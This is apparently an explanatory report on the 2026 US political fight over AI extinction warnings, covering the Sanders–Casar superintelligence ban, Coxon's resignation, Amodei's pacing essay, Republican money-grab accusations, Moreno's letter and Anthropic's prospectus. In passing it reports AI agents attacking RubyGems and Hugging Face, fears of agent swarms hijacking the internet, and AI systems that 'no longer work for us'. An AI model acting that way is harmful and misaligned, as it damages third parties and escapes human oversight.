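Sanders had threatened Senate action, but he had little power to deliver it. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) called a bill led by a progressive unlikely to pass in that Congress and predicted "messaging bills and public pressure campaigns" instead. If Democrats won either chamber in November, they could also subpoena the chief executives. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had already asked for hearings. In a letter dated August 10, he and others urged Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to schedule them immediately (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026).

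Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and unveiled the text on September 23. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, define superintelligence in two ways. It can be a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. It can also be a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody in the US could build or deploy either kind. (President Trump was using the word differently. The day before, he had told the United Nations that he would call all AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.)

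The second definition describes an existential risk. The first is much broader and might cover products already on sale. If Brockman was right about Astra, OpenAI was arguably selling a system that fits the first definition three weeks before the sponsors published the ban.

The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate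 death penalty," which usually means the government dissolves it.

Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold the companies "to their words," but it goes well beyond what they promised. None of the three had pledged never to build superintelligence, or to let the government decide when a pause should end. The computing threshold fixes the main weakness of the pledges, because a company can't avoid it by judging its own model safe. Casar argued that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry," Roll Call reported. However, a president who appointed nobody to the new department, or a Congress that refused to fund it, could extend a temporary pause indefinitely.

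Some AI company employees endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, who thought that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity." Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach." Others objected that a pause only in the United States would let China catch up. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would direct the government to seek similar agreements on superintelligence.

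Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and had struggled to agree on even modest AI rules. It had not become law by the start of December. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar were still pushing for it on December 1, after Amodei had proposed his own slowdown legislation.

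## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the Republican reply that they were a money grab

In the three weeks before Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill, Anthropic employees said more bluntly than before that AI could kill everyone, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. Several Republican senators then dismissed the warnings as a way for the companies to help their own business.

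### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the AI industry. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," and that this was "not a marketing stunt." Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that the post had more than 115 million views by the following evening.

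Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the hazards clearly kept going because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

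Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend), replied the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

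Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and he gave no calculation for it. It covered a longer period than Coxon's warning, which ran only to the end of the decade. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers kept building AI partly because of "commercial incentives" and partly because they thought less responsible competitors would otherwise get there first, Common Dreams reported. So one of the people giving the warning acknowledged a financial motive for building AI, while the Republican critics would allege a financial motive for the warning itself.

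More bad news followed that week, in two stories that did not depend on any estimate of the chance of extinction. Anthropic said it had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for a slowdown. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions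 of dollars in damage. That would be an enormous catastrophe, but it is a much smaller claim than Hubinger's.

Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He thought they could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong," a line that PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) also quoted.

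His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and on its own.
2. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress." Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
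3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

This was much less than the pause Sanders had asked for a month earlier. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training," and the only step Anthropic took alone was to give the evaluators access. It would limit its speed only once its competitors agreed.

Amodei also mentioned that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture because of its warnings and its support for regulation. He published the essay during Anthropic's quiet period.

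### Trump calls it a hoax

Trump answered on the evening of Monday, September 14, in a series of posts on Truth Social, calling the idea that AI threatens humanity a "HOAX." ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail. He wrote that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." According to Edelson's *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026), he also wrote that his administration had stopped AI "people" like Amodei from doing bad things, and that Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel.'"

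Trump wrote that the only reason for the "attack" on AI and data centers was that the United States was leading every other nation, and that China was the only one happy about it. "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" he added. He did not say the companies were trying to make money. There is some tension in his position, because he also boasts of restraining AI executives and so presumably thinks they could do something harmful.

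Other Republicans offered gentler interpretations. Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired the House AI task force, thought Trump was objecting to excessive regulation, not to all oversight. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Trump was only playing down the doomsday predictions, and took him to mean that people are not all "going to be dead in 10 years," according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). But Hubinger had not predicted that everyone would be dead in 10 years, and someone who puts the chance of that at, say, 15% still expects humanity to survive.

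### What Cruz, Scott and Budd said

The accusation about money came from Congress. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) published short interviews with three Republican senators on September 23.

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he saw "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies." He said the companies were asking the government to take charge of everything, "lock us into market dominance" and stop new competitors.

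Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, people came to him all the time asking him to regulate them, and that this "means I don't want any competition." He also said that people with families "shouldn't be building something" that will kill those families.

Ted Budd of North Carolina asked, "Are they generating their own demand for future security products?" He opposed a slowdown because China wasn't slowing down, but he wanted the companies to focus their engineering on safety.

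Raw Story appears to be the only outlet that carried these interviews, but House Republicans had made similar accusations the week before. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) drew on their interviews with Fox News Digital. Brad Knott of North Carolina distrusted large companies that hoped to use "big government to suppress competition." Troy Downing of Montana, who had founded an online calendar company, said that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop their own work. Since they didn't, he concluded that "there's something else going on there."

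Downing's argument is close to Scott's remark about families, and it is a fair challenge to the companies. Coxon and Marks had already given one answer, that developers expect a less careful rival to take the lead if they stop. That could explain why a frightened company with no hidden motive keeps building. It is also a convenient belief for a company, since it leads to the same decision as wanting to make money.

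Scott's two remarks don't fit together very well. If the companies are exaggerating the danger to get regulated, they are not really building something that will kill anyone's family. If they are building such a thing, it matters much less whether regulation would also protect them from competition. His second remark would have fit in Sanders's letter.

Cruz also made an argument that did not depend on the warnings being false. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he told Politico, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots," according to Nellis's hostile commentary *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (2026).

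### Which of these motives would a share sale serve?

The phrase "money grab" comes from Raw Story's headline. In the remarks it published, none of the three senators mentioned investors or Anthropic's coming share sale. Cruz and Scott accused the companies of trying to shut out rivals, and Budd wondered whether they wanted to sell security products. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno connected the September warnings to the share sale.

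The accusation of shutting out rivals repeats the capture charge from 2023, and a company could profit from shutting them out without going public. But a share sale would help the owners profit sooner. If investors expected Congress to protect Anthropic from competition, they would expect higher profits and pay more for the shares before any law had passed. They had little reason to expect such protection in September 2026, when the president had just called the danger a hoax and the House was about to leave Washington until after the midterm elections.

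Amodei's essay supported this charge better than the senators did. An agreement among the leading companies to limit their speed could stop a company in fourth place from catching up by working faster. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He may have meant only that no company should lose out by being careful, but a smaller competitor could reasonably worry about who would set the limits.

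Budd's theory fits some dangers better than others. A company that warns about AI-enabled cyberattacks might well sell more AI for defending against them. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Todd Young of Indiana was warning that week about such attacks on hospitals and electric grids. It is harder to see what security product a warning of human extinction would sell. Hubinger's statement would be especially poor advertising, because he said that Anthropic did not know how to solve the problem. Like shutting out rivals, selling security products would help a share sale only indirectly, by raising expected sales.

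A share sale directly serves only the third motive, raising money. The theory is that investors who hear that a technology could destroy the world will conclude that it is powerful enough to make a fortune. The timing invited suspicion. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion in its IPO, according to The Business Index's newsletter *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026). But the newsletter's headline suggested that his departure might hurt the valuation. Amodei's essay also fits the theory poorly, because investors in a company valued at $2 trillion are paying for fast growth, and he was proposing to improve its products more slowly.

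The motive fits OpenAI less well. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year "given everything happening with safety." OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had already told its staff to expect a listing in 2027, but the decision does mean Altman was not raising the alarm to sell shares that fall.

### The American Prospect's explanation

The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, was also suspicious of the companies. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so quickly. Cruz thought the companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors, but on the Prospect's theory, a slowdown would benefit them even if no competitor disappeared.

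Suppose two companies must each spend $20 billion on their next model to keep half the market. If one waits a year, it saves the money for now but loses customers to the other. If both wait, they keep their customers and neither has to spend the $20 billion that year. Each company would therefore like to slow down, but only if its rival does too. The second step of Amodei's plan would arrange roughly that. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making such agreements. Wimbish and Dayen wrote of "cartelization" and pointed to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up an organization to regulate themselves.

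Outsiders could not properly check the theory in September because both companies' accounts were in draft registration statements that were still confidential. But the public evidence counts against the strongest version of the theory, that the companies could no longer afford to race. Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share sales in history, and two months later it sold its shares at a higher price than the market had expected. A company that can raise that much money can pay for another model. OpenAI postponed its own sale, which would be a strange choice if it were running out of cash, although a company with weak finances might also want to delay publishing its accounts.

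The theory also doesn't explain well why Amodei changed his mind in September 2026, since the companies had been spending heavily for years. The Hugging Face attack is a simpler explanation. His plan might not have saved much money either, because training would continue and Anthropic would put more effort into safety research.

A weaker version of the money-grab accusation is hard to rule out. A company that spends this much has a financial reason to welcome a joint slowdown, though it might also sincerely want one for safety. Evidence that Amodei was afraid would not show that he didn't care about the savings.

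Wimbish and Dayen also reported that Amodei told the CBS program *Face the Nation* he wanted the public and the government to "have a stake" in AI. They took this as a call for taxpayers' money, but he may have meant a say in how AI develops, since he wrote in his essay that society must have one.

The Prospect favored using existing laws instead of panicking. Trump had also argued that the government already had enough power over the companies, though he and the Prospect presumably wanted that power used differently.

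### What Coxon gave up

Coxon lost money by leaving Anthropic, which is the best answer to the charge that the warnings were made for money. AI companies pay employees partly in equity (shares or rights to shares) that "vests," or becomes theirs, only after they have worked for a certain time. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months. He had been there for four, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

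If he had stayed two more months, his first shares would have vested around early November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. Axios did not report how many he would have received, so the size of the loss is unknown. He had worked for three years at the two companies combined, but the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) referred to "3 years of working at the lab," which would make his lack of vested shares hard to understand.

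Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, so his post could have made him richer if frightening people about AI raises the value of AI companies. But he also attacked OpenAI in the post, and his warning added to the pressure for laws that could hurt its business, so it would have been an odd way to promote his remaining shares. Mills noted that researchers who had earlier resigned from other companies over safety, particularly Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

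His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence about the people who stayed. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic and Amodei still ran it, so neither had given up anything comparable. Hubinger's post is most convincing where it was unhelpful to his employer. His agreement that AI was dangerous might have made Anthropic sound powerful and responsible, but he added that the company had no plan for the worst danger, which a rival or an investor's lawyer could quote against it.

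### Republicans who took the warnings seriously

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said AI risk was "not a hoax" and suggested that anyone telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America." John Kennedy of Louisiana, who had asked Altman about his pay in 2023, now worried about "the Terminator risk," in which AI systems become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us." Obernolte feared "a Chernobyl moment" and wanted Congress to act soon.

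These lawmakers had no special knowledge of what Coxon or Amodei privately believed, and an election was seven weeks away, but their reaction shows that the money-grab theory was not the settled Republican view. Not every Democrat believed the warnings, either. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee, who spoke anonymously, as saying of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." That lawmaker thought people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

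Members of Congress who took the warnings seriously responded in different ways. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, promoted a bill to help organizations identify the AI agents on their networks and cut off suspicious ones. Ralph Norman of South Carolina did not think the danger was a hoax, but when asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, he said the subject was "too complex."

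The House passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs that week and adjourned until after the election. The day after Coxon resigned, Common Dreams quoted Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise as saying that the Senate committee responsible for technology policy, which Cruz chaired, had no hearings on AI scheduled for the next four months.

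## Bernie Moreno's letter to Dario Amodei

On October 5, 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Dario Amodei about the share sale, which Cruz, Scott and Budd had not mentioned in their September attacks. He wrote that he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to put their "hard-earned savings" into Anthropic while warning them that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction." *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) is the source of the quotations in this account of the story, which Axios reported first.

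Moreno was concerned about retail investors, people who buy shares with their own savings. He objected to a company frightening people while asking for their savings. He called Amodei's approach "alarmist," but in the published accounts of the letter, he does not claim that AI is safe or that Anthropic invented the danger to raise money.

Before entering politics, Moreno sold cars in Ohio and founded a company that put vehicle titles on a blockchain. He won his Senate seat in 2024 with the help of about $40 million in advertising from the cryptocurrency industry. He sits on the Banking Committee, which oversees the SEC, and on the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. In July 2025 he voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but so did 98 other senators, so the vote is weak evidence of his own views.

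In the letter, Moreno wrote "super intelligence," or SI, where most people would write AI. President Trump had signed an order six days earlier telling federal agencies to use the new name. The order did not apply to senators, but Moreno chose to follow it. This makes a letter about extinction somewhat confusing. When Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan to align superintelligence, he meant future systems far more capable than people, but Moreno's term also covers simpler AI such as an airline's chatbot.

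### The evidence that Anthropic was warning of extinction

Moreno cited statements by three people: Jacob Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei himself.

Coxon's accusation that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" is poor evidence of what Anthropic was telling the public, because Coxon had just resigned and was attacking the company. Hubinger still worked there, and Moreno correctly reported Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. But Hubinger gave it as a personal view, as Common Dreams noted at the time.

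Hubinger's number was also fairly ordinary for the field. Fortune (2026) compared it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI. The researchers answered four years before Anthropic tried to go public, so they can't have been trying to promote the share sale. Moreno could still object to Anthropic's staff making such predictions publicly just before an IPO.

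Amodei's own words matter most because he runs the company that was selling the shares. Moreno quoted him telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him." This links Amodei to Coxon's warning only loosely, since he could accept most of what Coxon said and still reject the warning about the end of the decade or the idea that Anthropic was gambling. They clearly disagreed about something important, since Amodei kept building when Coxon left.

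The clearest evidence that Amodei had personally warned of extinction comes from May 2023, when he signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the statement, and Sam Altman signed it too. Moreno was therefore right that the head of Anthropic had told the public AI might wipe them out, even though some of the evidence he cited was weak.

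### Where the 25% comes from

Moreno also wrote that Amodei had put the chance of SI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Amodei gave that figure at an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025, about a year before the letter. People often quote it as his "p(doom)," slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. The label doesn't make the number more precise, because researchers have never agreed on what counts as doom.

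Amodei had explained a similar figure more fully in a 2023 podcast interview with the investor Logan Bartlett. He put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, on the scale of human civilization, at between 10% and 25%. His estimate combined the risk of the models themselves going wrong with the risk of people, organizations or countries misusing them or coming into conflict over them.

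Extinction is only one of the outcomes such an estimate covers. An engineered epidemic that killed a hundred million people would presumably count as things going really, really badly, and so would a dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Someone who saw a 5% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of some other disaster would also answer 25%. If Amodei meant the words in roughly their ordinary sense, his estimate for extinction could be anywhere from almost zero to 25%.

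Moreno quoted the phrase accurately and did not call it a chance of extinction. But he put it alongside Hubinger's estimate, which was about extinction, and used both to support a question about extinction. Stan does not mention any explanation of the difference. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic's chief executive thinks there is a one-in-four chance of human extinction.

Moreno concluded from these statements that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse." That is a lot to infer from four statements when two were by other people and Amodei made a third a year before the letter, long before Anthropic filed to go public.

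### A valuation of 42 times revenue

Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion for Anthropic, about 42 times its revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $48 billion a year. He or the investors he relied on probably multiplied the latest quarter's revenue by four. In August, Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. Four such quarters would total $46 billion, and $2 trillion is about 43 times that.

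Anthropic was growing so quickly that the multiple depends heavily on the period chosen. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Doubling that gives $32.6 billion a year and a multiple of about 61. So Moreno did not exaggerate how expensive the shares would be, and could have made them sound much more expensive.

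Moreno was also repeating other people's guesses about Anthropic's valuation. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion when trading began in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). That is between 31 and 32 times the revenue implied by the letter.

The price that investors were discussing had roughly doubled since June, when Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) gave Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion. Revenue growth is a simpler explanation for the increase than the theory that fear sells shares, though the warnings had also grown louder over the same months. The half-year and second-quarter figures imply that Anthropic took in less than $5 billion in the first quarter, so its revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next. Semafor reported that Anthropic was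 also aiming for as much as $200 billion a year by 2028, and at that level a $2 trillion valuation would be only ten times revenue.

### What Moreno asked for

Moreno wanted AI companies to stop scaring people. He urged Amodei to put more emphasis on how SI could improve Americans' lives, strengthen national security and counter threats from AI, according to 李's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. He added that dealing with the risks of frontier AI did not mean pausing development or giving up American leadership in technology, whereas Sanders had cited the dangers of AI in August as a reason for the companies to pause. The published accounts mention no demand that Anthropic cancel the share sale or disclose more to investors.

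Moreno's advice could leave small investors worse informed, even though his question sounds like a defense of them. If Amodei believes there is a 25% chance of disaster, someone about to put their savings into his company would want to know. A chief executive who dwelt on cures and national defense at a road show, and left out a danger he believed in, could also expose the company to lawsuits, because Section 12(a)(2) covers misleading oral statements made to sell shares. Moreno might reasonably reply that the danger belongs in the prospectus, in sober language, and that Amodei didn't need to talk about it on television as well. But many retail investors are more likely to watch an interview than to read a document with 90 pages of risks.

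Amodei had already written at length about AI's benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. By August 2026, seven weeks before Moreno advised him to say more about the benefits, he seemed to doubt that more promises would help. In a post on X, he acknowledged that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world," and he thought the best way to answer critics was by "actually curing cancer" and other diseases, according to Semafor.

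Moreno complained in particular that Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary" did not tell Americans how the technology could defend against the threats he warned about. This is a fair request for cyberattacks, because a model that can find a security hole for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who can then fix it first. The request is much harder to meet for the danger Hubinger described, since he said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for it. Two weeks earlier, Budd had wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products. If Amodei had followed each warning with an account of how Anthropic's models could help, he would have pleased Moreno but given Budd more reason for suspicion.

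### China

Moreno feared that the focus on worst-case outcomes would crowd out other concerns, and he did not want the United States to lose its lead. But Amodei had himself been vocal about restricting sales of advanced American chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). In February 2026, Amodei had met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, where Moreno sits, during a trip to Capitol Hill. President Trump had recently allowed limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and David Sacks opposed a House bill to tighten the limits.

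In May, Anthropic published a 5,500-word policy paper on the same subject. The company warned that letting China catch up could lead to AI-powered mass surveillance and make it harder to monitor AI safety, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI*. Anthropic took a harder line against China than the president did, at least on chips.

Moreno could answer that chip limits slow down China, while Amodei's September proposal would slow down American companies. The difference matters because Amodei's proposal left coordination with authoritarian governments to the last step. If American companies slowed down first and China never agreed, the United States could lose some of its lead.

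Coxon, whom Moreno cited as evidence, was skeptical of this kind of argument. Moreno treated losing to China as one of the dangers of AI, but Coxon thought the fear of losing to a rival added to the danger. He told Axios that AI developers sometimes had an "excessive paranoia of China", and of OpenAI, which could help justify pushing ahead. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published his remarks almost four weeks before the letter.

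### A Democratic complaint in the same week

That Monday two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal, also wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials about AI companies' influence. 李 reports that the senators asked whether lobbying had weakened the administration's rules for testing AI models.

According to the senators, who relied on press reports, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a strict plan in May. Each frontier model would have undergone 60 days of government evaluation and then 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and the government could have blocked a model that posed unacceptable risks. Executives at companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the administration made the plan narrower and voluntary. After Mark Zuckerberg and Elon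 Musk reportedly raised concerns with Trump, the testing period shrank from 90 days to 30. Trump signed the result as an executive order in June.

If this account is right, it raises a harder question for Anthropic than Moreno's complaint about tone did. Amodei called for mandatory testing in his June essay, only weeks after his company had reportedly objected to a mandatory plan. The two positions may be consistent, since Anthropic could have objected to how this plan worked while still wanting binding rules. Amodei wanted qualified third parties to run the tests, with safeguards against political favoritism. The company's comments on the draft would help to show whether those were its objections. Warren and Blumenthal asked for records of the companies' contacts with officials, the successive drafts, and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire, all by October 19.

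### What investors could read on October 5

Moreno wrote that trading in Anthropic's shares could begin as soon as that month. Anthropic did not file publicly until three weeks after the letter, as PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported on October 26, and trading began on November 19.

When Moreno asked how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest, the pre-filing rules still barred the company from asking the general public. But it was obviously preparing to do so, and Moreno's question would apply as soon as it did.

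SEC staff had been reading the draft since June, but the public could not see Anthropic's accounts. Those accounts would later show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, according to Hashim and colleagues. A small investor in early October might have known that Amodei feared a disaster and that the company might be worth $2 trillion, but not how much money it was losing. The law allows this because the company must publish its accounts before it can sell anyone a share.

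Some of the draft's contents seem to have reached the press. Stan wrote on the day of the letter that Anthropic's prospectus had already warned investors about risks from US government action. No public prospectus existed yet, so Stan must have been referring to a draft. The risk was publicly known. Four days after the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the government could shut the company down.

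Investors could also have known for months that Anthropic was seeking money while favoring a slowdown. In a blog post days after its confidential filing, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that developers everywhere agreed to it and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg reported on the post in June and noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing," or advertising its products by making them sound dangerously good.

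Anthropic had not yet published its prospectus when Moreno wrote his letter, so he could not compare what Amodei said in interviews with what the company told investors under threat of liability. The prospectus, published three weeks later, did warn of extinction. If it had left that warning out, Moreno would have had a much stronger case, because Anthropic would have been frightening the public while reassuring its shareholders.

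### Legal force, and Anthropic's silence

The letter had no legal force, because a single senator can't make a company answer. Compelling documents or testimony takes a committee. Moreno could have pressed either of his committees for a hearing, and his party held the majority on both. He wrote to Amodei rather than the SEC, which could not have stopped the sale simply because a chief executive had alarmed people.

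Anthropic is not known to have answered Moreno publicly. Neither Stan nor 李 reports a reply, and Amodei's August post responded to earlier critics.

The company's lawyers had good reason to advise silence. Under the same pre-filing rules, an open letter explaining why Americans should feel comfortable investing in Anthropic would have looked a lot like an illegal offer. Even the change Moreno wanted carried some risk, because a chief executive who praises his products more warmly just before an IPO may seem to be trying to increase demand for the shares.

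But these rules can't fully explain the silence. Amodei had published a long essay and given television interviews in September, during the same quiet period, so Anthropic evidently thought he could discuss the dangers of AI if he didn't discuss the offering. He could have told Moreno, without mentioning the shares, why he thought the public should hear about those dangers. Anthropic could also have answered privately and avoided a public argument with a senator whose committee oversees the SEC.

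## The existential-risk warning in Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, three weeks after Moreno's letter, Anthropic published its registration statement, which warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The same phrase was in a draft that Reuters had reviewed before Moreno wrote. The Straits Times published the Reuters report in late September as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), so Moreno could have read about the warning before writing his letter, although the filing itself was not yet public.

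### The sentence about extinction

The warning is a single 61-word sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. Anthropic writes that concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers," as well as by regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity if companies build and run it without appropriate safeguards, especially if people misuse such systems, copy them, turn them into weapons or give them "a high degree of autonomy."

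Anthropic reported in this sentence that people are worried, but did not say whether it agrees with them. The sentence is very safe legally, because to prove it false an investor would have to show that nobody had raised such concerns, and Hubinger and Coxon had raised them in front of millions of people. Giving its own view would have exposed Anthropic to more risk. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. If Anthropic had put the chance of extinction at 10%, a plaintiff could have asked where the number came from.

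The warning in Anthropic's prospectus gives no probability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, mentions Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, but that figure comes from his public statements, where it covered other outcomes as well as extinction.

Moreno had complained that Anthropic was frightening people too much, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought it had said far too little about the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company was downplaying the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus's sentence, although Anthropic did include the words "within our organization," when it could have attributed the fear entirely to outsiders.

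Some people had wondered whether a prospectus would mention extinction. In September The State of AI, a small website, predicted that the lawyers would describe the danger as a risk of regulation, reputational damage and legal liability. The prediction was partly right: Anthropic used the word "existential," but much of the surrounding text described harm to the company itself. It warned, for example, that an accident at any AI developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business."

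The possible end of humanity is a strange thing to find in a list of risks to earnings, but Anthropic was following disclosure rules, which require companies to explain how each risk affects the business or the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argued that the filing had little about the risks to everyone else and that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) made a similar point: "Nobody asked the rest of us." Investors who find the risk too high can refuse to buy the shares, but that doesn't protect them or anyone else from the technology, and securities law was never meant to provide that protection.

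### What Anthropic wrote about its own models

Anthropic was more direct about its own products, telling investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Amodei had feared more in his 2023 Senate testimony, when he thought AI might soon supply every missing step, but Anthropic was now describing existing models.

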